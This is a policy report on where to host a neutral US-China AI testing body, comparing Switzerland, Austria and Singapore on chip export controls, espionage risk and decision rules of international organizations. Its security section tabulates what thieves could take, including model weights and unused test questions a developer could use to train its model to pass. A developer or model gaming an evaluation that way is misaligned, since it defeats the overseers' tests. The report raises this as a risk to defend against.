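China has its own export controls, though it has less power over the chips themselves. It dominates rare earth refining and gallium production, which chipmakers and their suppliers depend on. It has required export licences for gallium and germanium since August 2023 and for several rare earths since April 2025. In October 2025 it announced that foreign companies would need its permission to sell some products containing even tiny amounts of Chinese rare earths, with separate reviews for advanced chips. It suspended that rule the next month under a trade truce with the United States.

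These controls would affect a Swiss facility mostly through its suppliers. A shortage might delay new equipment or raise its price, but it would not stop machines already running. Beijing could do more damage by keeping its models and data at home. Its list of restricted technologies has included some AI methods since 2020, and companies must pass a security assessment before sending abroad any data that the state considers important. A Chinese company's records of how it trained its model might well fall under that rule.

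Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so a testing body could download them without asking the Chinese government. It would need Chinese cooperation to get unpublished models and the training records that could show how a published model was made.

### What the three countries already have

Switzerland is the best equipped for public research. Its Alps supercomputer, in Lugano, has 10,752 Nvidia chips, each about as fast as an H100, and researchers used it to train the language model Apertus. A testing centre could in principle take over part of the machine, but scientists already compete for time on it, and the centre would need its section isolated from the rest.

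Austria's newest research computer, MUSICA, has roughly a thousand H100s. This is enough for useful tests, but the machines are split between Vienna, Linz and Innsbruck, which makes them harder to guard. Singapore's national supercomputing centre has 320 H100s in one of its systems. Singapore has far more commercial data centres than Austria, with over 1.4 gigawatts of capacity, but little land or spare electricity. It stopped approving new data centres for about three years from 2019, and in 2024 it planned to add at least 300 megawatts.

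Singapore's role in the chip trade has also brought it trouble. Companies there often buy chips and have them delivered elsewhere, so about a fifth of Nvidia's sales were once recorded under Singapore, although very few of the chips went there. In early 2025 prosecutors charged three men with fraud over servers worth about $390 million, which went on to Malaysia. The authorities are also investigating Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, over suspected false declarations about servers. The digital minister, Josephine Teo, said the authorities had asked for American help and received very little from the server maker Supermicro, according to CNA's *Singapore seeks to ensure 'trusted access' to AI infrastructure under US restrictions*.

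CNA's *Singapore assessing impact of new US chip export controls* reports that, after the new licence rule, the Singaporean government said it was working on "trusted access" for local companies and would act against those who broke its laws. This is sensible because BIS considers how well a country enforces its own export controls and cooperates with American investigators. But the more Singapore helps the United States keep chips from China, the harder it may be to persuade China that a testing centre in Singapore is impartial.

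Switzerland's difficulty is with the European Union, which plans to pay for far larger AI computing centres and its own version of a "CERN for AI". Switzerland rejoined the EU's main research programme under an agreement signed in November 2025, but the EU may still close sensitive projects to non-members. *Building CERN for AI*, a plan from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, would admit Switzerland, Britain and Canada from the start as trusted partners. The plan would cost an estimated €30 to 35 billion over three years, and the EU has not promised to follow it.

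If excluded, Switzerland would lose researchers and access to machines. Exclusion would do less harm to a testing centre meant for the United States and China, since Beijing would hardly regard an EU laboratory as neutral. Austria could use the EU's machines as a member, but the EU would decide who else could use them.

### A centre with 1,000 chips and one with 50,000

A rough calculation shows how much the facility's size matters. It counts each Nvidia GB200, which joins two AI processors to a general-purpose one, as one accelerator. By the American measure, a GB200 is about as fast as five H100s.

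The Centre for Future Generations wrote that €400 million would buy and connect about 5,000 chips, or €80,000 each. The other figures are round assumptions: each chip uses 4.5 kilowatts, including its share of cooling; each megawatt of capacity costs €10 million to build; electricity costs €0.15 per kilowatt-hour and is used all year; and each chip performs 2 × 10¹⁵ useful calculations a second in training. Staff, guards and replacement chips would cost extra.

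| | 1,000 accelerators | 50,000 accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and connections | €80 million | €4 billion |
| Building and cooling | €45 million | €2.25 billion |
| Power | 4.5 megawatts | 225 megawatts |
| Electricity each year | €6 million | €300 million |
| Time to train a model with 10²⁶ calculations | 19 months | 12 days |
| Test a finished model for dangerous skills | Yes | Yes, many models at once |
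| Train a model further to reveal hidden skills | Yes | Yes |
| Repeat parts of a training run to check its records | Small parts | Large parts |
| Build a leading model from the beginning | No | Possibly |

The small centre would cost about €125 million to build, which any of the three countries could afford. Switzerland's Alps supercomputer already has about twice the small centre's computing power. The large centre would use more than 3 percent of Switzerland's electricity, or three-quarters of the extra capacity that Singapore planned in 2024. It would have been about five times the Diffusion Rule's cap for a middle-tier country.

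A facility can test finished models with fewer than 50,000 accelerators. It would want that many if it had to repeat whole training runs or do its own research on the most advanced systems. With that many, however, it could build a dangerous model itself, and both governments would worry about who controlled it. A smaller centre is therefore cheaper and easier for them to accept.

The body might even stay below the remote-access limit, which is about 150 GB200s. That is 15 percent of the small centre, so dividing the machines equally between the American and Chinese sides could exceed it. But 150 units are enough to run a very large model and question it at length. If the body never gave Chinese companies access to more than that at once, a Swiss site might not need a licence under the new rule. In Singapore, the body would still need a licence for the chips themselves.

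### Where the supply could stop

Washington could act at several points after the facility opened:

- *Spare parts*: some chips fail every year, so a centre that could not replace them would slowly shrink.
- *Software*: the controls cover software connected with the chips. The machines would keep running without updates, but known security faults would remain open.
- *Models*: an order like the one of June 2026 could end access on the same day.
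- *People*: the government could refuse permission for American engineers to share controlled technology with Chinese colleagues.

The founders could prepare for some of this by buying spare chips before the first test and keeping copies of all the software, but these supplies would not give them access to future models. Beijing could likewise recall its specialists or forbid its companies to submit models. If either government refused to take part, the other would be unwilling to expose its own systems.

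The University of Surrey recommended in a press release about the June episode that countries negotiate access guarantees between governments instead of relying on commercial contracts. A government's promise would be better than a contract with Anthropic, which had to obey the order whatever it had promised customers. But the US government could break its promise too, and a small host would have few ways to respond.

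### Could the tests happen without a neutral chip centre?

Testers could go to the developer instead. The model's weights would stay in California or Hangzhou, and nobody would have to export chips. This is the easiest option for allies, but between rivals it would expose the test questions to the developer. Chinese testers in California might also need deemed-export licences.

Remote access costs even less, because an evaluator in Geneva could send questions over a secure connection and read the answers with almost no computing power in Switzerland. How much the evaluator learns depends on the level of access. RUSI's *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* distinguishes black-box, grey-box and white-box access. With black-box access the tester sees only the answers, while white-box access also opens the model's internal workings. A developer will allow a rival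 black-box access much more readily than white-box access. But answers alone may not show whether the developer has supplied the model it uses itself, and access could end as quickly as it did in June 2026.

The United States and China could also each supply equipment to a neutral site under a treaty. Each would trust its own machines and use them to check the other's results. ITER, an experimental fusion reactor under construction in France, is a partial precedent. Its members include the United States, China, Russia and the EU, and they contribute many of the parts. A large magnet coil from Russia arrived in February 2023, a year after the invasion of Ukraine. France is a NATO member, so the agreement and the members' investment in the project evidently mattered more than neutral territory. However, AI chips can be used by an army or a competitor, unlike a magnet built for one reactor,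 which has little use elsewhere.

A treaty exemption would have to cover Chinese chips as well as American ones. According to TechRound, the US government warned in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world breached US export rules, because Huawei had probably relied on American technology without a licence. The government later softened the wording, but the legal risk remained. Without an exemption, a Swiss operator that switched on the Chinese half of the facility could lose its supply of American chips.

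## Can neutral capitals protect AI secrets from spies?

Neutral capitals could protect an AI testing body from thieves and ordinary hackers, but probably not from a major intelligence service that made stealing its secrets a priority. Foreign states have spied on organizations in Vienna and Geneva for decades. They have also done so in NATO countries, for example in The Hague. Neutrality is therefore only part of the problem, and the body's best protection would be to hold few secrets.

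### Why spies gather in diplomatic cities

An intelligence officer abroad usually needs an official job as cover. A city with many embassies has plenty of suitable posts, and the diplomats who hold them are immune from arrest. When the host catches one spying, it can ask the officer's government to lift the immunity. If that government refuses, the host can do little except expel the officer. In spring 2026, Austria asked Russia to lift the immunity of embassy staff and then expelled them, according to Vindobona's *A Blow to “Antennenwald”*, which counts 14 expulsions since Russia invaded Ukraine.

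The targets are also close together. More than 40 international organizations have offices in Austria, so an intelligence officer posted to Vienna can spy on several of them. The local security services are small for the number of foreign officers they have to watch.

Countries other than Russia do this too. In 2004 The Washington Post reported that the United States had intercepted phone calls of Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA in Vienna, and was searching the transcripts for material that could help remove him. An AI body should expect its own member states to spy on it too.

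### Austria's espionage law

Austrian law sets a prison term of six months to five years for running or supporting a secret intelligence service "to the detriment of the Republic of Austria", according to JUSLINE's *§ 256 StGB Geheimer Nachrichtendienst zum Nachteil Österreichs* (2025). Vindobona's *No More “Island of Spies”* explains that spying on the UN or the IAEA from Vienna has therefore not been a separate crime unless prosecutors could prove direct harm to Austria. Newsday reports that a second offence, with a maximum sentence of two years, covers military intelligence services working for a foreign power. That offence might not apply to someone who stole test results from a civilian AI body.

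Earlier attempts to close the gap failed. A motion in parliament, Austrian Parliament's *Bundesgesetz, mit dem das Bundesgesetz vom 23. Jänner 1974*, would have added foreign states and international organizations to the main offence. A later justice minister's plan also came to nothing. On 11 November 2026 the government agreed on a new bill. trend's *Spionagegesetz* lists its main changes:

- Spying on an EU body, or on an international organization with its seat in Austria, would carry up to five years in prison.
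- The maximum for spying on Austria itself would rise from five years to ten.
- Recruiting an agent would become a crime, and so would agreeing to be recruited.

According to ERR's *Austria muudab Vene spionaaži piiramiseks seadusi*, the foreign ministry expects parliament to pass the bill early in 2027 and the law to take effect that February, so the old gap remains until then.

The bill would help against corrupt employees and contractors, who have no diplomatic immunity. It would do less against embassy officers. The historian Thomas Riegler, quoted by *trend*, does not expect spying to fall automatically. Prosecutors say they lack the staff for such complicated cases, but the justice minister, Anna Sporrer, disputes that the reform needs many more people.

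Heute's *A bisserl absurd* reports that security expert Martin Kreutner warned of a diplomatic minefield, since almost every embassy in Vienna, not only Russia's, has antennas on its roof. His objection would be particularly serious for an AI body, because if Austria prosecuted people who stole the body's secrets for China but ignored those who did so for the United States, Beijing would have good reason to doubt Austria's impartiality.

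The FPÖ (2026), a right-wing opposition party, objects that the new offence of spying on EU bodies does not require the accused to work for a foreign power, so the state could prosecute an investigative journalist. The party has an interest in attacking the government, but the wording matters because an AI evaluator who tells a newspaper that their institution hid a dangerous result should not face the same charge as a spy.

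Austria is also rewriting its rules on classified information. According to ÖVP's *Gerstl* (2026), a press release from the chancellor's party, a second bill would extend the security rules to companies and research institutions and punish unauthorized disclosure with up to three years in prison. A draft published by the Austrian Parliament provides for security certificates for companies and facilities. A testing body could ask its suppliers to obtain one, but the body would then depend on the Austrian authorities' ability to keep secrets.

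### The raid on the BVT and the Ott affair

On 28 February 2018, when Herbert Kickl of the FPÖ was interior minister, Austrian police raided the country's domestic intelligence agency, the BVT. Prosecutors were acting on an anonymous dossier that accused agency officials of misconduct. The police seized a large amount of data, and foreign services feared it included material they had shared. A Vienna court later ruled most of the searches unlawful. Several partner services shared less with Austria after the raid, and the government replaced the BVT with a new agency in December 2021.

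Prosecutors now say that two of the agency's own people started the affair. In July 2026 they accused Egisto Ott, a former BVT chief inspector, and Martin Weiss, his former superior, of writing the dossier (Lindorfer, *Causa BVT*, 2026). The charge is breach of official secrecy (News.at, *Weitere Anklage gegen Egisto Ott*, 2026).

By then a Vienna jury had found Ott guilty of spying for Russia. In May 2026 the court sentenced him to four years and one month in prison, close to the maximum for espionage. According to Vindobona's *Vienna Espionage Thriller*, the jury found that Ott passed on data from the work phones of three senior interior ministry officials, which had fallen into the water on a boat trip. It also found that he sold a laptop containing another EU country's intelligence information to Russia's FSB for €20,000. His lawyer has appealed, so the verdict is not final.

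Prosecutors said that Ott sent the phone data to Moscow through Jan Marsalek, an Austrian former senior manager of the German payments company Wirecard. Marsalek fled through Austria in 2020 as the company collapsed, and German police want him for fraud. According to Antena 3's *Fost ofițer de informații austriac, condamnat*, investigators believe he is in Moscow and that he directed a group of Bulgarians whom a London court convicted of spying for Russia. Ott denied working for Moscow and said he had taken part in an undercover operation with a Western service.

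The Insider's *Jury finds former Austrian intelligence officer Egisto Ott guilty of espionage* reports that foreign services had raised concerns about Ott as early as 2017. The BVT suspended him, but his network kept operating. Other countries have had similar failures. Germany, a NATO member, arrested an officer of its foreign intelligence service in December 2022 on suspicion of passing secrets to Russia.

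The affair still matters for anyone choosing a host, because the host's security service would probably learn the names, addresses and travel plans of an AI body's staff in order to protect them. An official who sold that list would help a foreign service find people to bribe or threaten. The body could reduce this risk by vetting its own employees and telling the host only what it needs to issue visas and provide guards.

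### Switzerland and its cipher machines

Switzerland's Federal Intelligence Service wrote in its 2025 assessment that the threat from espionage remained high, mainly from Russia and China. In 2023 it estimated that at least a third of the roughly 220 people at Russia's missions in Bern and Geneva worked for Russian intelligence. Chinese officers rely more on non-diplomatic cover, such as research, journalism and business. Neutrality probably makes Russian espionage worse, because Switzerland did not join other European countries in their mass expulsions of Russian diplomats after 2022.

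Short meetings attract spies too. In 2015 the security company Kaspersky found spying software at hotels that had hosted talks on Iran's nuclear programme. Swiss prosecutors searched a site in Geneva, and Austria opened an inquiry. Many experts suspected Israel, which denied involvement, and the Swiss prosecutors never identified the culprits.

In 2019 intruders broke into dozens of UN servers in Geneva and Vienna. The UN did not tell the public, and it asked many staff to change their passwords without explaining why. The news agency The New Humanitarian revealed the intrusion in January 2020. The UN called the attack serious but did not say who was responsible.

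Because of the UN's legal immunity, no data protection authority could make it disclose the theft. The rule that an organization's premises and archives are inviolable keeps the host's police out, but it doesn't stop foreign hackers. An AI body with the same immunity should promise in its founding treaty to tell its members about a theft within a fixed time, perhaps 72 hours, and to let outside specialists investigate.

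The Crypto AG affair raises a different doubt about neutral hosts. Crypto AG, a company near Zug, sold cipher machines that governments used to encrypt their messages. Customers trusted it partly because it was Swiss. In 1970 the American CIA and West Germany's BND secretly bought the company and had it sell many governments machines with weakened encryption, so that the two agencies could read their messages. More than 120 countries were customers over the years. The Germans sold their share in the early 1990s, and the CIA kept the company until 2018. Journalists from the United States, Germany and Switzerland published the story in February 2020.

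The victims included mediators. Algeria and Iran were both using Crypto machines when Algeria mediated between Iran and the United States over the American hostages in Tehran. A former head of the US National Security Agency told The Washington Post that he could usually answer President Carter's questions about how Iran was reacting.

A Swiss parliamentary inquiry found in November 2020 that Swiss intelligence had known since 1993 that foreign services owned the company, and had later benefited from the arrangement. For most of that time, the intelligence service did not tell its ministers. China was never a major customer, but its officials can reasonably ask why they should trust Swiss security equipment now. A declaration of neutrality would not reassure them. They would need to inspect the body's machines and software themselves, which could require the American licences for sharing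 controlled technology.

### Singapore

Singapore's Official Secrets Act targets spying that harms the country's safety or interests, so, as in Austria, prosecutors might have to show that theft from a guest organization also hurt Singapore. A 2021 law against foreign interference deals mainly with covert attempts to influence politics. The much stronger Internal Security Act lets the government detain people without trial.

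Singapore used this power against Dickson Yeo, a Singaporean doctoral student who recruited Americans to write reports for Chinese intelligence. An American court jailed him in 2020, and Singapore detained him after he came home. In 2017 Singapore had expelled Huang Jing, a Chinese-born American professor, for working with a foreign government, which it did not name, to influence policy.

American spies have also caused trouble there. In 1965 Prime Minister Lee Kuan Yew revealed that the CIA had tried to buy secrets from a Singaporean intelligence officer. After American officials denied it, he published a letter of apology from the US secretary of state.

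In July 2025 Singapore's government announced that a group known as UNC3886 was attacking the country's critical infrastructure. Security companies link the group to China, but ministers did not blame any country. This discretion helps Singapore stay on good terms with both China and the United States. It could be a drawback for an AI body, whose American members would want to know whether China had broken in.

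### The Hague as a comparison

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons is based in the Netherlands, a founding member of NATO. In April 2018 Dutch officers caught four members of Russian military intelligence trying to hack the organization's network from a car parked beside its headquarters. The organization was then examining the nerve agent used against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in England. The four men had diplomatic passports, so the Dutch expelled them. They had planned to go on to Switzerland, where a laboratory at Spiez analysed samples for the organization.

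Four years later, the Dutch stopped a Russian officer posing as a Brazilian from starting an internship at the International Criminal Court. Hosting in an allied country did not deter Russia in either case.

Alliance membership may have helped the Dutch respond, since British intelligence worked with them on the 2018 case, but neutral Switzerland's service took part as well. Protection seems to depend on whether other services trust the host enough to warn it, and Austria lost some of that trust after the raid on the BVT.

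### What an AI body would have to protect

| What the body might hold | Who would gain most | What they could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | A rival developer or government, or a criminal group | Run the model without paying to train it, and remove its safeguards |
| Results of dangerous-capability tests | Armed forces and terrorist groups | Learn which model can help with a weapon, and how |
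| Software flaws that a model found and nobody has fixed | Intelligence services and ransomware gangs | Break into computers before the repair |
| Developers' secrets, such as training methods and release dates | Competitors and investors | Copy the methods or trade on the news |
| Unused test questions | The developer whose model is due for testing | Train the model to pass |
| Staff records | Any intelligence service | Find people to recruit or threaten |

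The host state could also be tempted to take an AI body's secrets. Heute reports that Austria is buying software to monitor encrypted messages, and that it could be ready by the end of March 2027 if the Constitutional Court allows it. Such software often depends on flaws that the phone's manufacturer has not fixed, so a list of such flaws at an AI body in Vienna would also be useful to the Austrian police.

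*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at RAND, an American research organization, sets out the best-known standard for protecting weights. It identifies 38 kinds of attack and defines five levels of security. A company at the highest level could plausibly stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. Such an operation might involve 1,000 specialists, last for years and cost up to $1 billion. RAND judged that no AI company could yet reach this level, and that a company would probably need help from national security agencies to do so.

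A neutral body would find that help hard to accept. If the US National Security Agency designed the body's defences, China would suspect another Crypto AG, and the United States would be just as alarmed by Chinese help. Swiss or Austrian agencies would be more acceptable to both, but they have far fewer people and would have to defend the site against both powers.

Some of RAND's measures do not depend on a great power's help. The body could keep very few copies of the weights, isolate the machines that run them and limit how fast data can leave the building. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. If the limit were 10 kilobytes a second, a thief would need more than three years to copy it out. But a description of an unfixed software flaw may fill only a page, which the thief could send in under a second or memorize.

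### Designs that leave less to steal

An institution that doesn't hold model weights denies spies the most valuable target. It can test a model remotely while the developer keeps it, though the institution still has to protect the test questions and answers.

The body could limit what spies can steal after a test by publishing a short agreed result and deleting the full record after, say, 90 days. But nobody could then re-examine the evidence if a government disputed the result. It would be better for the developer to keep the full record and for the body to keep a short code computed from it that would reveal any later change. Software flaws need a different rule because the makers must hear about them quickly. Telling a company covered by Chinese rules may also inform the Chinese government, because those rules require companies to report flaws in their products to the government within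 two days.

**Testing at developers' sites** keeps the model and the company's methods at home, but moves much of the risk to the evaluators. A Chinese team flying to California would carry its test questions on devices that American officials could search at the border. The company would also have to admit people it suspected of spying.

**Splitting custody** means encrypting the stored records and dividing the key among several parties. If the United States, China and the host each hold one part, and any two parts open the records, either an American or a Chinese intelligence service could open them by recruiting the host's key holder. The founders could make the host's weakness much less important by requiring both the American and Chinese parts. Either government could then block access to a record that embarrassed it, so this rule suits model weights better than accident reports.

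A divided key protects records only in storage. During a test the machines have to decrypt the data, so both governments would first want to check the hardware for the kind of hidden weakness that Crypto AG built into its products.

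## Does a neutral seat matter more than membership and decision rules?

A neutral seat probably does not matter more than membership and decision rules. When members have quarrelled, decision rules have usually determined whether an organization could spend money, fill posts and begin new work. Its access to the places it needed to see has depended mostly on what the members wanted. The seat has had more effect on who could attend meetings. This conclusion rests on comparing individual organizations, because the main statistical studies of how long organizations survive did not test the effect of a neutral host.

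### What the survival studies measured

*Death of international organizations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2018) followed 561 intergovernmental organizations founded between 1815 and 2005 and found that 218 of them, or 39 percent, had died by 2015, at an average age of 23. It counted an organization as dead if its members had dissolved, merged or replaced it, or if it had done nothing for more than ten years.

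She then used a proportional hazards model, which estimates how much each characteristic changes an organization's risk of death. Each additional member was associated with about a 3 percent lower risk. Technical and scientific organizations had about 40 percent less risk than economic ones, and European organizations had about seven times the risk of global ones. The membership result could partly reflect reverse causation, since successful organizations attract members and failing ones lose them.

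Debre and Dijkstra (2020), in *Institutional design for a post-liberal order*, used the same kind of model on 150 organizations between 1815 and 2014. They counted 36 real deaths separately from 16 replacements and 9 absorptions into other bodies. Organizations with more than 50 staff had between a tenth and a quarter of the risk of death of smaller ones, though only four large organizations in the sample died. Wars between members had no clear effect.

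Staff size may be a sign of support as much as a cause of survival, because governments give more staff to organizations they value. Debre and Dijkstra also treated an organization as small if the historical literature gave no sign of a sizable staff. Records are worst for organizations that died, so some of those may have been wrongly counted as small. Still, most proposed AI secretariats would start with fewer than 50 people, which would put them in the group that died more often.

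Debre and Dijkstra also found that the effect of majority voting, compared with consensus, changed as organizations aged. Their estimates imply that a five-year-old organization with majority voting had about six times the risk of death of one that required consensus. The risks were equal at about 13 years, and by 30 years the risk with majority voting was about a fifth of the risk with consensus. These figures are imprecise because only 12 of the 60 organizations with majority voting died. Debre and Dijkstra suggest that the effect changed because voting coalitions take time to settle.

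To find out whether organizations were doing anything useful, Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, classified 70 economic organizations year by year from 1948 to 2013. An organization was alive if it met and its members traded at least as much as expected from their size and distance from each other. It was a "zombie" if it kept meeting but its members traded less than that. About 52 percent were alive, 38 percent were zombies and 10 percent were dead.

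Gray found that organizations were more often alive when their staff had real freedom to make policy and when their headquarters was in an attractive city. She measured attractiveness by the extra pay that American diplomats receive for hardship postings. The Caribbean Community, for example, put its secretariat in Georgetown, Guyana, to honour the country's prime minister. The city later became poor and violent, and the secretariat had trouble filling senior posts. At roughly Georgetown's level of hardship, an organization was as likely to be a zombie as to be alive.

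*When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* finds that one member's departure often has no effect on an organization's lifespan, while several departures raise the risk of death. *The Death of Major International Organizations* identifies 21 major organizations that have died since 1815 and finds that major organizations die at a much lower rate than minor ones. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's later study, *What Kills International Organizations?*, puts more weight on outside shocks than Debre and Dijkstra do. The two results are compatible if a world war kills many organizations at once but most wars between two members do not.

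### Nobody tested the seat

None of these studies checked whether the host state was neutral. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni recorded the location of an organization's members but not of its headquarters. She also left out voting rules, because they are hard to compare across organizations founded centuries apart. Debre and Dijkstra included voting rules but not the seat. Gray recorded the seat, but measured only how good a place it was to live. Geneva, Vienna, The Hague and Singapore are all comfortable postings, so her measure cannot distinguish neutral hosts from allied ones.

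A researcher could run the test. Correlates of War's *Intergovernmental Organizations (v3)*, the dataset behind much of this research, lists which states belonged to which organization in each period. Union of International Associations' *Countries in which intergovernmental organization headquarters are located, ranked by continent* (2024) counts principal secretariats by country. The researcher would need to add whether each host was neutral or non-aligned in each year, because this can change, as it did when Sweden stopped being non-aligned in 2024. The useful sample would be organizations that had two rivals as members when those rivals fell out, and there may be only a few dozen.

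The First World War offers a rough version of this test. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni counted 47 organizations on the eve of the war, of which 16 died during it or in the following decade. Nine of the 12 European organizations died, but only four of the 25 with worldwide membership. Two of the 19 technical organizations died. She names six technical bodies as examples of long-term survivors. Three, which dealt with telegraphs, post and patents, had their offices in neutral Bern. The other three were in Brussels and in or near Paris. Germany occupied Brussels for most of the war, but the bureau there, which published customs tariffs, survived. Six examples prove little, but they fit the view that members needed these services and would have revived them wherever the office was.

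The commission that managed shipping on the Danube survived the same war, but only after Germany, Austria, Russia and Turkey had lost their places on it. An AI body that expelled China and carried on with American allies would also count as a survivor in this kind of data, although it would have lost its purpose.

The League of Nations is one of the four large organizations in Debre and Dijkstra's sample that ceased to exist. It had a neutral seat in Geneva and hundreds of staff, and most of its decisions required unanimity. Japan and Germany announced their withdrawal in 1933, and Italy in 1937. After France fell in 1940, Switzerland was almost surrounded. The League's economists moved to Princeton and the International Labour Organization to Montreal because their neutral host was too hard to reach.

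### Organizations on a rival's or an ally's soil

The United Nations in New York is the most important comparison, because its host, the United States, is one of the rivals. Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution on its invasion of Ukraine on 25 February 2022. Two days later the Council called an emergency session of the General Assembly by a procedural vote, which no member can veto. The Assembly then demanded a Russian withdrawal by 141 votes to 5. In April it suspended Russia from the Human Rights Council by 93 to 24. The votes did not make Russia leave Ukraine, but they let the organization take a position.

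In March 2024 Russia used its UN veto to block the renewal of an expert panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea, and the panel closed when its mandate expired at the end of April. Eleven governments set up their own monitoring team that October. Russia also blocked the renewal of the OSCE's mission in Ukraine, although the OSCE is based in neutral Vienna and the UN in New York.

The OPCW, the chemical weapons body in The Hague, has its seat in a NATO country. If its members cannot reach consensus, they decide questions of substance by a two-thirds majority. In June 2018, despite strong Russian objections, they voted 82 to 24 to let the staff identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria. That November they voted 99 to 27 to approve a budget, which Russia also opposed. Russia lost its seat on the 41-member executive council in 2023 after failing to win enough votes, but it stayed in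 the organization, and inspections of chemical plants continued. The same two-thirds rule had let the United States remove José Bustani as director in 2002.

Russia had little to gain by leaving. It had finished destroying its declared stockpile in 2017, so the remaining inspections were only a small burden, and leaving would have looked like an admission of guilt. Inspections of the most advanced AI models would be a much greater burden on the United States and China.

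ITER, the fusion reactor in France, has seven members: China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States. From 2003 the members quarrelled openly over the seat, with China and Russia supporting the French site and the United States and South Korea supporting one in Japan. They did not look for a neutral country. In 2005 Japan gave way in return for a larger share of the staff posts, the right to nominate the first director and a research programme of its own. Founders of an AI body could compensate the losing candidate similarly.

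The most important council decisions require unanimity, so Russia could have caused serious trouble after 2022. It kept delivering parts instead, because it wanted the research results and had already paid for much of its share. The agreement also requires members that leave to provide their full contribution to construction. The project's long delays came mainly from faulty components and the pandemic.

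The World Trade Organization (WTO) has a neutral seat in Geneva, but its rule for appointing appeal judges let one member stop it from hearing appeals in trade disputes, one of its main functions. A ruling takes effect automatically unless every member rejects it, including the winner, so the loser cannot block it. Members appoint appeal judges by consensus, however, so any one of them can block an appointment. The United States refused to agree to new judges, and in December 2019 the appeals body no longer had the three it needed to hear a case. A government that loses can now leave a dispute unresolved by appealing to a body that cannot meet.

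| Organization | Seat | Members | Decision rule | Funding | Outcome under strain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSCE | Vienna (neutral) | 57 states, including the US and Russia | Consensus | Yearly budget by consensus, plus donors | Lost its Ukraine mission and went more than four years without a budget |
| IAEA | Vienna (neutral) | Most of the world's states | Mostly simple majority, two-thirds for the budget | Compulsory dues, plus donors | Expanded its work in Ukraine, and Russia stayed |
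| WTO | Geneva (neutral) | 166 members, including the US, China and Russia | Consensus, except that rulings take effect automatically | Dues based on share of world trade | Appeals stopped in 2019, other work continued |
| CERN | Geneva (neutral) | Mostly European states | Mostly simple majority | Dues based on national income | Ended its cooperation with Russia |
| IIASA | Laxenburg (neutral) | Scientific bodies from both blocs | Three-quarters of the founders | A third each from the US and Soviet members, until 1982 | Survived the American government's exit with less money |
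| United Nations | New York (a rival's soil) | 193 states | Veto in the Security Council, majority or two-thirds in the Assembly | Compulsory dues | Council often blocked, Assembly still acted, Russia stayed |
| OPCW | The Hague (NATO) | 193 states | Two-thirds if consensus fails | Compulsory dues | Took on new work over Russian objections, and Russia stayed |
| ITER | France (NATO) | Seven, counting the EU as one | Unanimity for major decisions | Mostly parts that members build themselves | Russia stayed and delivered its parts |

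Institutions have had both good and bad outcomes in neutral states and in allied ones. Outcomes correlate more closely with the decision rule, though not perfectly. The OSCE, the WTO and the Security Council have all had to stop some of their work because a single state could withhold its agreement. ITER's members also have a veto, but none has used it to stop the project.

### The same city, or the same text

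The OSCE and the IAEA offer the clearest comparison. Both are based in Vienna, Austria, both include Russia as a member, and both faced the war in Ukraine. Their neutral seat cannot explain why the OSCE went without a budget while the IAEA sent more staff to Ukraine.

Voting rules explain much of the difference between the IAEA and the OSCE. If the IAEA had needed consensus, Russia could have stopped its board from condemning the invasion and held up its budget. If the OSCE had decided by majority, it would probably have kept its budget and its office in Kyiv. But no vote could have protected the OSCE's monitors in the occupied east, and the IAEA reached the Zaporizhzhia power plant only with both armies' consent. The two bodies also have different tasks, and their access depended on those tasks.

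A third organization in Vienna supports this reading. The Wassenaar Arrangement coordinates export controls on weapons and on technology that armies can use, including some computing equipment. It has 42 members, among them Russia and the United States, and makes decisions by consensus. Since 2022 Russia has reportedly blocked most proposed additions to its control lists. The United States and several allies have responded by adopting matching controls on their own.

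The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is an even closer comparison, because governments considered the same text under two different rules. Negotiators drafted it in neutral Switzerland, at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva. The Conference decides by consensus, so India was able to block the treaty there in August 1996. Australia then took the text to the General Assembly in New York, which decides by majority vote and adopted it on 10 September by 158 votes to 3.

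The vote could not make the treaty binding, however, because 44 named states must ratify it before it enters into force. Among those states, India, Pakistan and North Korea never signed, the United States and China signed but did not ratify, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

### How far these comparisons can be trusted

If rivals pick neutral cities when they already want to cooperate, organizations in neutral states should do better than others even if the seat itself has no effect. They do not clearly do better, which is evidence against the seat having a large effect. But rivals may also choose neutral cities for the subjects they quarrel about most, such as European security. Organizations there would then do worse because their subjects are harder, which could hide a benefit from the seat. Nobody knows which of these two biases is larger.

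Some choices of seat have little to do with rivalry. In August 2015, members of the Arms Trade Treaty voted on where to put its secretariat. According to *Walking the extra mile*, a book on how cities attract international organizations, Port of Spain led the first round with 32 votes, ahead of Geneva with 21 and Vienna with 14. Geneva picked up all of Vienna's votes in the second round and won with 35. The neutral seat did not bring in every major arms exporter. China joined in 2020, but Russia never signed, and in 2019 the United States said it would not ratify.

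There are also very few cases, and the organizations do very different things. A physics laboratory can replace Russian scientists more easily than the OSCE can replace Russia. Luck matters too, as when a well-connected Soviet official persuaded Moscow to keep paying for IIASA.

"Survival" is also hard to define. The OSCE was healthy throughout the war if judged by its number of meetings, because its ambassadors kept meeting in Vienna. The Korean armistice inspectors have existed for seventy years, although they stopped inspecting after three. Gray's policy brief for the United Nations University recommends comparing an organization's meetings and activities with its past record, which makes it easier to tell a temporary slowdown from lasting decline.

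An AI body would need measures closer to its purpose. Its members could track how many advanced models it tested each year, how many came from each rival, and how quickly governments answered its incident warnings. If it tested ten American and ten Chinese models one year and twenty American ones the next, the total would stay at twenty even though the body had failed to cover both rivals.

### The best case for the seat

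The seat has its strongest effect on who can take part. Besides refusing visas to Arafat and Abbas, the United States expelled 12 members of Russia's UN mission in February 2022, accusing them of spying. Austria, by contrast, let sanctioned Russian legislators attend an OSCE meeting. None of these decisions ended an organization, so a study of whether organizations survive would miss their effects.

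This would matter even more for an AI testing body. If the body were in California and the United States delayed visas for Chinese engineers, China could not check the equipment, regardless of the voting rules.

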